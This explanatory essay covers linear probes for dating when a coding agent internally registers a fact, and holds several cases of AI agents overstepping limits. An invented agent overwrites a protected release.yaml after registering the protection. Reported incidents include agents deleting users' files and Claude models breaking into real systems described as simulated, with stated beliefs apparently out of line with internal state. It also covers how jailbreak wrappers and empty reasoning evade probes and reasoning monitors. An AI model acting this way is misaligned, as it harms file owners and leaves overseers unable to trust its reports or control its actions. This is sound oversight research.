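# When does a language agent know? Dating internal knowledge that its behaviour does not yet show

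## What does it mean to read a fact from a running agent?

A language agent is a large language model that works on a task over many steps, using tools such as a command line or a web browser. Programmers give such agents real software to repair, and the agents sometimes damage it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) covers 207 incidents and exploits in which agents harmed users' files. Of these, 44% were writes, such as replacing a source file with a stub, and 39% were deletions. After such damage, the owner will want to know whether the information that should have prevented it had registered inside the model, and if so, when.

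A researcher can use a linear probe to test whether the numbers a model computes internally carry a given piece of information. The probe is a small classifier trained on those numbers. Applying it at successive points of a run may show where the information first appears.

### The run as one growing text

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works. A program around the model, called the harness, combines standing instructions, a list of tools and the user's request into a prompt. Software converts the prompt into tokens, whole numbers that each stand for a word or part of a word, and the model generates further tokens one at a time. Its output often begins with reasoning, a passage of working notes, and ends with either a message to the user or a tool call, such as a request to run a shell command. The harness executes any tool call,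 appends the result to the text and queries the model again. Each cycle of reasoning, tool call and result is a step, and a single request can take hundreds of steps.

Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026), in *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, treat a run of $S$ steps as one long string, made up of these pieces in order:

$$C,\; A_1,\; O_1,\; A_2,\; O_2,\; \ldots,\; A_S,\; O_S$$

Here $C$ is the initial context, $A_s$ is what the model writes at step $s$, and $O_s$ is what the tool returns. The coding agents took a median of 52 steps and about 36,000 tokens per run.

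The prompt normally only grows during a run. Bolin points out that each prompt is an exact prefix of the next, so a warning that arrived at step 6 is still in the same place at step 18. But when the text gets too long, Codex compacts it, replacing it with a shorter substitute that the model works from afterwards. Anyone dating the agent's knowledge therefore has to check whether the substitute still contains the warning.

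### Activations

Inside the model, every token has its own list of numbers, called the residual stream. The list has 2,048 entries in the two models that Silva and colleagues studied. The token passes through a stack of layers, and each layer takes its input from the list and adds its output back in. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel between layers. What one layer adds stays there for later layers unless one of them removes it. An activation is the state of one token's list after one layer.

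Information also moves between tokens through attention, which copies it from the residual stream of one token into that of another, so an activation at step 18 can carry information from a tool result at step 6. It moves only from earlier tokens to later ones. In the architecture introduced by *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the decoder, which generates text, gives all later positions zero weight by setting their attention scores to minus infinity. Agents run on models of the same kind, so the activation at a token depends only on the text up to and including that token.

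Dating relies on a model's activations at each step being independent of later text. An investigator with the saved transcript and the same model can rerun the text after the incident and recover the activations of step 9, unaffected by anything in step 18. But the probe's weights are learned from other runs that people labelled in hindsight, and a label at one step may describe events after that step. A high score at step 9 may therefore be only a good prediction of what happens later.

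The choice of token also matters because information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones. When a warning arrives at step 6, the model's representations of the tokens in steps 1 to 5 don't change. The information is present at the warning's own tokens and at any later token to which attention carries it. A probe that reads a different token may find nothing, even though attention can still retrieve the warning from a few thousand tokens back. Researchers often read at the latest token because only the last position has access to the entire input, as *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) notes. The chosen combination of token and layer is the read point.

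### The linear probe

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the method to study what the separate layers of a network contribute. The usual version is logistic regression:

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $h$ is the activation at the read point, $w$ holds one weight for each number in $h$, and $b$ is a constant. The product $w \cdot h$ multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the results, so it measures how far the activation lies along one direction. The function $\sigma$ maps the total to a number between 0 and 1.

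In *Reading an impending file overwrite inside GLM-5.3-Flash*, Sarfati trained a probe to tell whether a coding agent's next shell command would change a file that existed before the agent started work. The probe read layer 35 at the token that opens the tool call, before the model had written any of the command. On one call that did overwrite files, $w \cdot h + b$ came to 3.63, which gives $p \approx 0.97$. This does not mean a 97% chance of an overwrite in ordinary use, because half of the training examples were overwrites, compared with roughly one in fourteen of all the shell calls the agent made.

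To train a probe, a researcher collects many runs, records the activation at each read point, labels it yes or no, and adjusts $w$ and $b$ until $p$ is high for the yes cases and low for the others. The language model stays frozen. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) treats this separation between probe and model as the method's main limitation, because a successful probe shows that the activations correlate with a property but not whether the model uses it. Until separate tests have checked this, we can say only that the property is "decodable", meaning that it can be predicted from the activations better than from some stated baseline.

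Researchers must then test the probe on runs it wasn't trained on. Silva and colleagues recorded 22.4 million activations, but these came from only 1,231 programming tasks, and neighbouring tokens in a run mostly share a label. If they had split the tokens at random between training and test sets, a probe could have scored well by recognising the task, so they kept all runs of a task on the same side of the split. They also retrained each probe on shuffled labels, and its performance fell to chance. Sarfati split the data more strictly, by repository, with eight for training and four for the final test.

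Most studies report that test as an AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic* (Hanley and McNeil, 1982) shows that this area is an average over every pair of one positive and one negative case. A pair counts as 1 if the positive case has the higher score, ½ if the scores tie and 0 otherwise. In the paper's example, a reader rated 109 CT images for abnormality on a five-point scale. The 51 abnormal and 58 normal images make 2,958 pairs, the points add up to 2,642, and the AUROC is 0.893. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1. The AUROC measures ranking across a whole collection of cases, so turning one run's scores into a date also requires a rule about thresholds.

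### A protected file and four dates

Suppose a coding agent makes 40 tool calls while trying to get a failing test to pass. The result of its sixth call contains a line stating that the file `release.yaml` is protected and must not change without approval. A probe for "this file is protected" first passes its test at step 9, and the agent first mentions the protection in its written reasoning at step 14. At step 18 the agent overwrites the file and carries on with the task.

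| Date | Step | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| Entry: the fact is in the text | 6 | the transcript |
| Onset: the fact is decodable | 9 | probe scores at successive read points |
| Mention: the agent refers to the fact | 14 | the reasoning or a message |
| Act: the agent overwrites the file | 18 | the command and the changed file |

The lead time, from the onset to the first visible sign, is five steps here. The act comes nine steps after the onset.

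An agent may never mention the fact in its reasoning. Sarfati ran GLM-5.3-Flash at its highest reasoning effort, but in the collection where the shell was its only tool, the model wrote no reasoning before about half of its calls. Of the 546 overwrites in that collection, 58.4% followed an empty reasoning block, so a monitor that reads the reasoning would have no text to read for those calls.

The same study's set-up closely resembles the invented run, with a budget of 40 calls and, for some tasks, a prompt that forbade any change to existing files. The model obeyed that prompt, making 2,110 shell calls under it without overwriting a file. Every overwrite that Sarfati's probe detected was one the agent was allowed to make.

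### Why the order matters

Suppose the probe never fires before step 18. The notice was in the text, but this probe found no trace of it in the agent, which suggests that the agent failed to take it in. Repeating the notice just before each write might fix that. If the onset comes at step 9, as in the table, the agent registered the protection and went ahead anyway. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on the Alignment Forum, draws roughly this distinction, calling a bad action a mistake if the system caused harm without realising it, and misalignment if it knew the action violated the user's intent and proceeded. The two need different remedies, because a filter that holds destructive commands for approval will stop a confused agent, but a model that is deliberately subverting its overseers will find a way round it.

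The onset might also come after the act, for example if an error message at step 20 mentions the protection. An apology at step 21 would then be no evidence that the agent knew about the protection at step 18. Apologies are also not the usual reaction. Among the reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* where the agent's reaction is known, 21% describe an apology and 68% describe the agent carrying on as if nothing had gone wrong.

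All of these runs leave behind the same overwritten file, which is why *Model Incrimination* treats behaviour alone as insufficient to establish misalignment. The agent's own account can also be unreliable, as Anthropic learned after its Claude models, during cybersecurity exercises, broke into real systems that their prompts had described as simulated. In July 2026 the company reported that the models appeared to have believed the systems were simulated, because their reasoning kept referring to a simulation. It later wrote that it should not have made such strong claims based on what Claude said it believed. For the most serious incident, analyses of the activations weakly suggested that the model's statements were sometimes more confident than its internal state, or inconsistent with it.

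An early onset doesn't prove bad intent either. In another of these incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that attacking it was part of the exercise. When Anthropic reran parts of the transcript with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. The agent in the invented run could likewise have registered that `release.yaml` was protected and taken the user's request as the approval.

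Reading a fact early is also useful in practice, because a signal at step 9 leaves time to stop an act at step 18. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes how probes have moved from diagnosis to live monitoring, where they often work earlier and with less compute than classifiers that read text. But a probe that detects only that the file is protected would make a poor alarm, because it would likely fire in every run where the agent reads the notice, even when the agent then leaves the file alone.

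### What the probe learned to predict

An onset date marks when a probe first detects whatever its training labels described. These labels differ a good deal between published probes, and only some of them describe a fact.

The label for whether the file is protected records a state of the world. `release.yaml` was protected from the first step, so its label never changes during the run, and the training data must include other runs in which a similar file is free to edit. Before step 6, the probe should do no better than guessing, unless it can infer the answer from the file's name. Silva and colleagues instead probed for whether the code passes its tests at a given moment. They obtained the labels by running the tests after every edit, and their best probe reached an AUROC of 0.83. The transcript may never state such a fact, in which case the fact has no entry date.

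An intention ("I will edit this file") belongs to a particular call. In the example, the label is yes at step 18 and no at the other 39 steps. Sarfati labelled each call by comparing the files after it with a snapshot, and the probe reached 0.986 on held-out calls. These labels record outcomes, which can differ from intentions. In one run, the agent wrote a script to patch a file, a stray change of directory made the script fail, and the agent ran it again successfully; only the second call counts as an overwrite. The probe's few false alarms were mostly attempted edits that had failed, so Sarfati concludes that the probe follows intent. It would date the decision to edit `release.yaml` but wouldn't show whether the agent had registered the protection.

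For a forecast such as "this run will fail", the researcher labels every step of a run with its final outcome. *Doomed from the Start* (2026) uses probes trained on such labels to abandon hopeless runs early; for one pairing of model and task, the AUROC rose from 0.591 in the first round to 0.896 in the third. A forecast can succeed without using anything that happens in the run. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that attempts two tasks ten times each, solving one nine times and the other once. A predictor that ignores the runs and gives every attempt its task's failure rate has an AUROC of 0.900 over all twenty attempts, but exactly 0.500 within either task. Such a predictor could mark the protected-file run as likely to fail when it was still at step 1, before the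 notice had arrived.

The remaining target is an outside verdict, such as "this run is unsafe" or "this answer is deceptive". *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) uses the same logistic formula as above, with deception as the label. A verdict can cover many things, and a probe may learn whichever of them was easiest to detect in its training data. In *False Sense of Security* (2025), a probe for malicious requests to the model Gemma-3-4b-it was 99.6% accurate on data like its training set but 34.2% accurate on AdvBench, another collection of harmful requests. In the invented run, the output of a probe for "unsafe" might jump at step 4 because the agent had opened a file full of passwords. That would be two steps too early to have anything to do with `release.yaml`.

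## When does an agent count as representing, having access to or acting on a fact?

In the invented run, a probe first detects from the agent's activations at step 9 that `release.yaml` is protected. Whether the file's owner can conclude that the agent knew this from then on depends on what "knew" means. The word can mean several things that need different tests, and an agent can pass one of these tests and fail another at the same step.

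### Decodable, accessible, acted upon

The protection is decodable at step 9 because the linear probe can predict it from the activations there. A fact is accessible if the model gives the right answer when asked or forced to choose. To test this, an investigator can copy the run up to step 9, append a question such as "Does changing `release.yaml` need approval?" and record the answer, leaving the original run unchanged. The model must also give the opposite answer in runs where the file is free to edit, because otherwise a model that calls every configuration file protected would pass.

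An agent acts on a fact if changing the fact changes what the agent does. To test this, the investigator replaces the notice with one that permits edits, reruns the agent many times from that point and compares how often it overwrites the file. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, recommend such comparisons for judging whether a model is deliberately deceiving someone. Their example is a dog that whines at the door because it wants to play in the garden. If it keeps whining when its owner is plainly sceptical, it is probably whining out of learned habit, not to change the owner's mind.

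Acting on a fact is different from obeying a rule. Suppose an agent removes a write lock before overwriting a file, and would have skipped that step if the file had been unlocked. It has acted on the fact that the file was protected, even though it violated the protection.

A fact can be decodable without being accessible. A probe might read the protection from the activations at step 18 while the model, asked at the same step, says that no restrictions apply. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) reports a similar gap for facts that models learned in training. It used behavioural tests on 13 models, not probes, to separate facts a model has encoded from facts it can recall. Letting the models reason before answering recovered 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but didn't directly know. An accessibility test should therefore specify whether the model may reason first, since a model could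 fail to give a fact immediately but recall it after reasoning.

An agent can also have access to a fact without acting on it. Suppose the agent, when questioned at step 18, correctly answers that the file needs approval, but overwrites the file just as often with the notice as without it. By naming the file, the question may have caused the model's attention to retrieve the notice, which the agent's work on the failing test might not have done. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) draws a related distinction between occurrent attitudes, which are active at a given time, and dispositional ones, which are inactive but can be activated. A correct answer shows only that the model could use the fact when prompted.

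The order can also be reversed. Smith and colleagues discuss a model trained to summarise loan applications, with rewards that favoured certain nationalities and a penalty for mentioning nationality. It learned to describe disfavoured applicants more critically. This could be deliberate concealment or a reflex. If it is a reflex, the model might be unable to report what it is responding to. So the date of one of these states can't be used as the date of another.

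### The activations hold no more than the text

What exactly does the probe find at step 9 that wasn't there at step 6? In terms of information, nothing. Let $X$ be the prefix, $\phi(X)$ the activation at its last token and $Y$ the fact. The mutual information

$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X)$$

is the amount by which reading $X$ reduces uncertainty about $Y$, for a reader with unlimited computing power. The argument then runs as follows.

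1. The model's weights are frozen and an activation depends only on the prefix, so the same prefix always produces the same activation. The agent's randomness comes from sampling tokens, and each sampled token joins the text.
2. Processing data cannot add information about something else. This is the data-processing inequality: $I(\phi(X);Y) \le I(X;Y)$.
3. If no two prefixes produce the same activation, some function recovers $X$ from $\phi(X)$. Applying the inequality to that function gives $I(X;Y) \le I(\phi(X);Y)$.
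4. The two quantities are therefore equal.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues made this argument about BERT, an earlier language model, in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020). They assumed that every activation is unique, as step 3 requires. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) later proved this for the state at the last token and showed that it still holds after training. The claim that activations contain nothing extra needs only steps 1 and 2.

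The weights hold general knowledge, for instance that software projects often guard their release files. This knowledge helps the agent interpret the text, but the weights are the same in every run, so they contain no information specific to this run.

A perfect probe would therefore first detect the protection at step 6 in every run, whether or not the agent drew any conclusion from the notice. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that a perfect probe gives insight into language but not into the model.

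Experiments by Pimentel and colleagues show that real probes are far from perfect. They trained neural-network probes to identify parts of speech in eleven languages, using either BERT's activations or fixed word vectors that ignore context. In theory the activations can't do worse, since they determine which word is present, but in six of the languages they did no better than the word vectors. Pimentel and colleagues attributed this to the difficulty of learning the necessary functions from limited data. They suggested that researchers study how easily information can be extracted, but didn't define ease of extraction.

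### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, supplied a definition by replacing the unlimited reader with a limited one. Let $\mathcal{V}$ be the set of prediction rules that the reader may use, such as all logistic regressions. A rule $f$ takes an observation $x$, or no observation ($\varnothing$), and assigns a probability to each possible value of $Y$. The uncertainty left for this reader is the lowest average penalty that any rule in the set achieves:

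$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log f[x](y)\right], \qquad H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log f[\varnothing](y)\right]$$

The usable information, or $\mathcal{V}$-information, is the difference:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)$$

Suppose the file is protected in half of the runs. Without seeing the activations, the best rule assigns 0.5 to each possibility, for a log loss of $-\log_2 0.5 = 1$ bit. If the best linear probe always assigns 0.9 to the truth, its loss is about 0.15 bits, so the activations contain about 0.85 bits of information usable by a linear probe. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible rule, usable information equals ordinary mutual information.

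Unlike mutual information, usable information can grow through computation. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message. A reader who can break the code learns as much from the encrypted text as from the plain text, but an ordinary reader can use almost none of the information until the message is decrypted. In *Conditional probing*, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) apply this to language models. If someone replaced every sentence with its own unique integer, the integers would contain as much mutual information as BERT's activations, but the activations are plainly more useful. The model makes a property easy to extract, and it does so at some point in the run, which can be dated. By step 9 of the invented run, the model has put the protection into a form that a linear probe can use at its read point.

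The date then depends on which readers are allowed. A small neural network might pass the same test at step 7, and the unlimited reader would pass at step 6. If one set of rules contains another, the larger set's best rule predicts at least as well, so in principle its onset is no later. In practice, the larger set can overfit a limited collection of runs and give a later onset. "Onset at step 9" is therefore shorthand for an onset at step 9 for logistic regression, at a given read point and against a given baseline.

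The baseline matters because some of what a probe extracts may be available without the activation. Hewitt and colleagues train one probe on the baseline alone and another on the baseline together with the activation, then subtract the first score from the second. In RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, ordinary probing suggested that part-of-speech information fades in the later layers. They found that only the part already available from the word itself fades. For the protected file, the baseline could be the file's name, so that the final score would exclude whatever can be predicted about the file's sensitivity from the name `release.yaml`.

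Usable information is also an average over many runs, but an investigator wants to date knowledge in a single run. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes a version for single cases, which can be negative when the reader would have predicted better by ignoring the input. Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, argues that a single activation is informative only relative to a way of decoding it, and measures this by how certain the probe's prediction is, whether or not it is correct. On that measure, a probe that wrongly predicted with high confidence that the file was free to edit would still be extracting information, so certainty at step 9 does not show that the probe is right.

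### From decodable to represented

No choice of reader is neutral. Hewitt and colleagues treat it as a hypothesis about how the model encodes the property. For Harding, one job of a probe is to stand in for the rest of the model, which reads the activation in a way we don't know directly. Linear probes are plausible stand-ins because some evidence suggests that models decode information linearly.

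Machine-learning papers often call any activation a "representation". *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) contrasts this with a narrower sense, in which the activation encodes information that the system can exploit. Harding gives three conditions for the narrower sense:

- **Information:** the activations carry information about the property.
- **Use:** the model uses that information to perform its task.
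- **Misrepresentation:** an activation can, at least in principle, be wrong about the property.

A probe succeeds if its average error on new cases is below a chosen threshold, and success establishes only the information condition. To test for use, Harding would alter the activation so that no plausible probe can read the property as well as before, leave everything else in it unchanged, and check whether the model performs worse. The misrepresentation condition is meant to explain failures. If the activation at step 18 marked `release.yaml` as free to edit, and the rest of the model relied on that, the overwrite would be an error about the file.

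*Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects the misrepresentation condition because it holds that representation and misrepresentation alone explain nothing. It also objects that Harding's account ties representation to a particular task, which it says a general theory should avoid. But this tie is useful for dating an agent's knowledge, because a model might use the protection when summarising the repository and ignore it when choosing a command. An investigator would want to know which of these tasks the test covered.

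Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, require more because they want to know when a representation is enough like a belief. A representation can meet each of their four requirements to a greater or lesser degree. The table applies the requirements to the protected file.

| Requirement | What it demands | Test for the protected file | Does a successful probe meet it? |
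|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The decoded answers are mostly true where the model should have true beliefs | New runs in which the file's status is known | Yes, for runs like those in the test |
| Coherence | Answers agree across negations, rephrasings and combinations | "Protected" and "not protected" get opposite scores | Not without further tests |
| Uniformity | The same decoding works across subjects | A probe trained on files also works on databases | Not without further tests |
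| Use | The model relies on the representation as it would on a belief | Altering the activation changes the output | No |

Accuracy alone is weak evidence that a probe tracks truth, because many other properties coincide with truth in any given dataset. Herrmann and Levinstein cite probes for true statements that were over 80% accurate on common facts. The training data contained no negated sentences, and when they added some to the test, accuracy fell to 40–60%. Coherence alone isn't enough either, since a probe that tracks "most Westerners believe this" can be about as consistent across sentences as one that tracks "this is true".

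It is hard to test whether an agent uses a fact, because its behaviour depends on its aims as well as its beliefs. An honest model and a deceptive one would both do better with accurate beliefs but would produce different text. Likewise, an agent that represents the file's protection but gives it no weight might overwrite the file just as often with the notice as without it. It would fail the test for acting on the fact, but this wouldn't show that it lacked the representation.

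These standards also apply to a single moment. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open how a model's beliefs should cohere over time, suggesting only that new information should perhaps not change some of them. So if the probe passes at step 9, fails at step 12 and passes again at step 15, their criteria don't settle whether the agent lost the belief in between or the probe failed to detect it.

### Does decodable information deserve the word "knowledge"?

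The least demanding answer draws on a long philosophical tradition that explains representation as carrying information, as smoke carries information about fire. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) argues that if this is all representation takes, nothing special prevents language models from representing the world, and successful probes are evidence that they do. Chalmers offers a looser vocabulary of "generalized" attitudes that avoids the question of whether machines have minds. In this vocabulary, even a thermostat plausibly represents the current temperature and has a target temperature as its goal.

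Another argument for the generous answer relies only on behaviour. On the interpretationist view, a system has a belief if attributing that belief to it predicts its actions well enough. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested this by asking each model for 16 different outputs on each of 500 cases in three settings: screening patients for kidney disease, playing the deduction game Werewolf and forecasting social-science experiments. The outputs included stated probabilities, yes-or-no decisions and bets. They inferred a single number, the model's degree of belief, from some of its answers and used it to predict the rest. For highly capable models, the predictions ranked cases correctly 80–95% of the time, while weaker models were much less predictable.

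Smolin and Wilder never looked at activations, so their results support using the word "belief" but don't support any probe. They branched a model's run after some initial reasoning, questioned the branches separately, and found that beliefs shifted meaningfully as the reasoning went on. This suggests that an investigator could also date an agent's belief by questioning copies of its run at successive steps. But Smolin and Wilder's cases concerned uncertain states of the world, not prohibitions buried in a tool's output.

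The strict answer is that an agent knows a fact only if the model itself can read the information and does use it. This answer starts from the deterministic-function argument. If carrying information were enough for knowledge, an agent would know everything in its prompt as soon as the text arrived, including a line it never used. Counting only usable information avoids this, but then whether the agent knew would depend on how capable an outside reader was. Chalmers observes that theories of mental content increasingly appeal to both information and use, and cites a model trained on the board game Othello. Researchers found a pattern of activity that marked a square as black. When they changed it to the pattern for white, the model chose moves that suited a white piece.

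The generous use does little harm in a monitor that only has to raise an alarm, because a signal can be a good warning whether or not the model relies on it. Accusing the agent of knowingly overwriting a protected file requires the strict use, and the onset at step 9 isn't enough by itself to support that accusation. The owner would also need a correct answer from a copy of the run stopped just before step 18, and evidence that the model uses what the probe reads.

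Even that might not settle what the agent believed. Smith and colleagues argue that attributing beliefs to current models is difficult and possibly underdetermined, partly because a prompt that appears only to make a model lie can change what it believes. Chalmers adds that an agent can believe a proposition, have it as a goal or merely suppose it. An agent that believed its whole environment was a simulation could answer correctly that `release.yaml` was protected, but mean only that it was protected within the simulation.

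## How is a series of probe scores turned into a date?

The procedure below dates the onset in the protected-file case to step 9, but several choices within it can change that date, whichever meaning of "knew" the file's owner adopts.

1. Choose the target, here whether `release.yaml` is protected.
2. Collect other runs, half with a notice that the file is protected and half with a notice that it is free to edit, and label the steps after the notice arrives.
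3. Choose a read point for each step, such as the token that opens the tool call, at one layer.
4. Train the probe on some tasks, and set its threshold using harmless runs of other tasks, meaning runs in which the file is free to edit.
5. Score every step of the run under investigation.
6. Apply a rule that turns the scores into an onset date.
7. Count the steps from the onset to the first visible sign, which gives the lead time.

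Labelling every step with the run's final outcome would mark the ordinary steps before a failure as failing too, which would make it harder to tell where the failure began.

An investigator should also settle steps 1 to 4 and the onset rule before scoring the run in question. Trying ten layers and reporting the earliest onset makes an early date more likely to arise by chance. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) tested probes as alarms for agents and fixed the layer, read point and threshold before looking at any test result.

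### One token or many?

Reading a single token per step can miss information present elsewhere. *Before the Last Token* (Doda, 2026) studied probes that use the activation at a prompt's last token to judge whether the prompt is harmful. The probes detected about 95% of plainly worded harmful requests in each of three models. When Doda wrapped the same requests in jailbreak templates (text designed to get a model past its safety training), detection fell to 72%, 87% and 64%.

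In all 279 missed prompts where Doda located the original request, the same probe fired on the request's own tokens, earlier in the prompt. Someone who checked the probe only at the last token would have wrongly concluded that the activations contained no sign of harm.

Taking the highest score over all tokens doesn't solve this. It flagged every jailbreak, but it also flagged every prompt in XSTest, a collection of safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones. In one model, the safe prompts averaged 0.23 at the last token, but their highest scores averaged 0.998. There are even more chances for error with agents, since the coding agents that Silva and colleagues studied used roughly 700 tokens per step.

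Doda had more success using the order of the activations. It compared how well two statistical models fitted a new prompt, one of how activations typically change over the course of a harmful prompt and the other of how they change over a harmless one. This recovered 652 of the 696 jailbreaks that the last-token probes had missed and flagged only 6–15% of the safe prompts. But it classifies each prompt as a whole, so it can't identify the token at which the evidence appeared.

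Another option is to pool the tokens read so far. In *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) applied probes at every token of seven models' written reasoning to predict whether the final answer would be harmful. They call the resulting series of scores a probe trajectory. On a scale from 0 to 1, single-token scores changed by an average of 0.26 from one token to the next. Over a whole piece of reasoning, last-token probes had an average AUROC of 0.72, compared with 0.91 for average pooling and 0.93 for max pooling, which keeps the strongest value of each feature the probe computes.

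Pooling scores over the whole prefix, however, can distort the date. Suppose the score of each token is 0 up to token 8,000 and 1 from then on. The running average doesn't reach 0.5 until token 16,000, and the later a change comes, the longer the average takes to show it. Chrabąszcz and colleagues likewise found that average pooling became less responsive as the reasoning grew longer. A running maximum rises at once, but a single misleading token can affect every later score. Averaging the token scores within each step separately would limit both problems.

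### Four rules for the onset

Let $p_t$ be the probe's score at step $t$ and $c$ a threshold. The simplest rule takes the first crossing:

$$t_{\text{first}} = \min\{t : p_t \ge c\}$$

A stricter rule takes the first lasting crossing, which requires $m$ high scores in a row and dates the onset to the first of them:

$$t_{\text{lasting}} = \min\{t : p_t, p_{t+1}, \ldots, p_{t+m-1} \ge c\}$$

The third rule ignores the threshold and looks for the largest jump between neighbouring steps:

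$$t_{\text{jump}} = \arg\max_t \,(p_t - p_{t-1})$$

The last is cumulative-sum change detection, or CUSUM, which dates from the 1950s and adds up evidence over several steps. It first converts each score to log-odds, $z_t = \ln\frac{p_t}{1-p_t}$, which are positive when the score is above 0.5 and negative when it is below. It then keeps a running sum that can't fall below zero:

$$S_0 = 0, \qquad S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + z_t - k)$$

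The alarm sounds when $S_t$ reaches a chosen level $a$. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) sets $k$ halfway between the average log-odds before and after a change, so that $S_t$ tends to fall before the change and rise after it. *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) points out that $S_t$ is the largest total that any starting point would give. An alarm therefore means that the evidence since some earlier step has added up to at least $a$.

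That earlier step is a better estimate of the onset than the step at which the alarm is raised. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) uses the standard backtracking rule, which dates the change to the last time the sum reset to zero.

The table gives invented scores for part of the protected-file run, with $k = 0$. All scores before step 5 are low.

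| Step | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score $p_t$ | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Log-odds $z_t$ | −1.39 | −0.85 | 0.20 | −0.41 | 0.41 | 0.62 | 2.94 | 2.94 |
| Sum $S_t$ | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.41 | 1.02 | 3.97 | 6.91 |

The same scores give three different dates, depending on the rule. With a threshold of 0.5, the first crossing is at step 7, and the first crossing that lasts three steps begins at step 9. The largest jump, from 0.65 to 0.95, is at step 11. CUSUM with an alarm level of 3 also raises an alarm at step 11, but its sum was last zero at step 8, so backtracking gives step 9 as the first step after the change.

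The choice of rule should depend on the target. A protected file stays protected, so it makes sense to wait for a lasting crossing or to accumulate evidence. An intention to overwrite the file may exist for only a single call, and a rule that needs three high scores would miss it. By contrast, a rule that picks the largest jump returns a date even when the file was never protected, because every run has a largest jump.

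The lasting crossing and the largest jump both depend on scores from later steps, so an investigator can use them after an incident, but a live monitor can't.

### A comparison with labelled onsets in robots

Park, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, checked two ways of dating a failure against labelled onsets. They studied models that turn camera images and a written instruction into a robot's movements. They trained a small network on the models' activations to score each moment of a run for failure, using only labels for whether the whole run failed. GPT-5.2 labelled where each failure began from videos of the failed runs. The table shows the average dates as fractions of the run's length.

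| Robot model | Labelled onset | Largest jump in score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 0.401 | 0.417 | 0.508 |
| π0 | 0.478 | 0.470 | 0.546 |

In a run of 40 steps, the highest score would come about three or four steps late, and the largest jump in score would be less than one step off. The score tends to peak when the failure is most obvious, for example when the robot drops the object, and to jump when the object begins to slip.

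These are differences between averages, so they don't show how far off the date is in a typical run. A jump five steps early in one run would cancel out a jump five steps late in another. The training also rewarded the network for scoring higher after its largest jump than before it, which ordinary linear probe training does not do. Four researchers agreed with GPT-5.2's onset labels in 90.7% of their ratings, but they were judging dates already marked on the video rather than choosing their own.

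### False alarms over a whole run

A threshold that looks safe for one step can be unsafe for a run. Suppose a probe wrongly crosses its threshold at 2% of harmless steps, and that errors at different steps are independent. The chance of at least one false alarm in a harmless run of 40 steps is

$$1 - 0.98^{40} \approx 0.55$$

With the first-crossing rule, more than half of harmless runs would receive an onset date.

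Runs with a real onset can also receive a false date. If the true onset is at step 12, the chance of a false crossing in at least one of the 11 earlier steps is $1 - 0.98^{11}$, or about 20%. An investigator can use the transcript to rule out some of these dates. If the notice arrived at step 6, any crossing before then can be discarded, which leaves six steps and an 11% chance of a false date that the transcript can't rule out in this way.

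To hold the false-alarm rate to 5% over the whole run, the rate per step, $\alpha$, must satisfy $1 - (1-\alpha)^{40} = 0.05$. This gives about 0.13%, one-fifteenth of the original rate.

Scores at neighbouring steps are correlated because they come from largely the same text. Gao shows that if each step has an error rate of $\alpha$ and nothing is assumed about correlation, the chance of at least one error in $n$ steps can lie anywhere between $\alpha$ and $n\alpha$ (or 1, if that is smaller). At 2% per step, the range for 40 steps is 2% to 80%. A rate of 0.05/40, or 0.125%, per step therefore keeps the chance for the whole run at or below 5%, however the errors are correlated.

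When errors are correlated, false alarms cluster, so fewer runs have one but each lasts longer. Requiring a lasting crossing is then less effective. With independent errors at 2% per step, requiring two crossings in a row cuts the share of harmless runs with a false onset from 55% to about 1.5%. If the overall rate is still 2% but a false crossing has a 90% chance of continuing at the next step, the same requirement only cuts the share from about 9.5% to about 8%.

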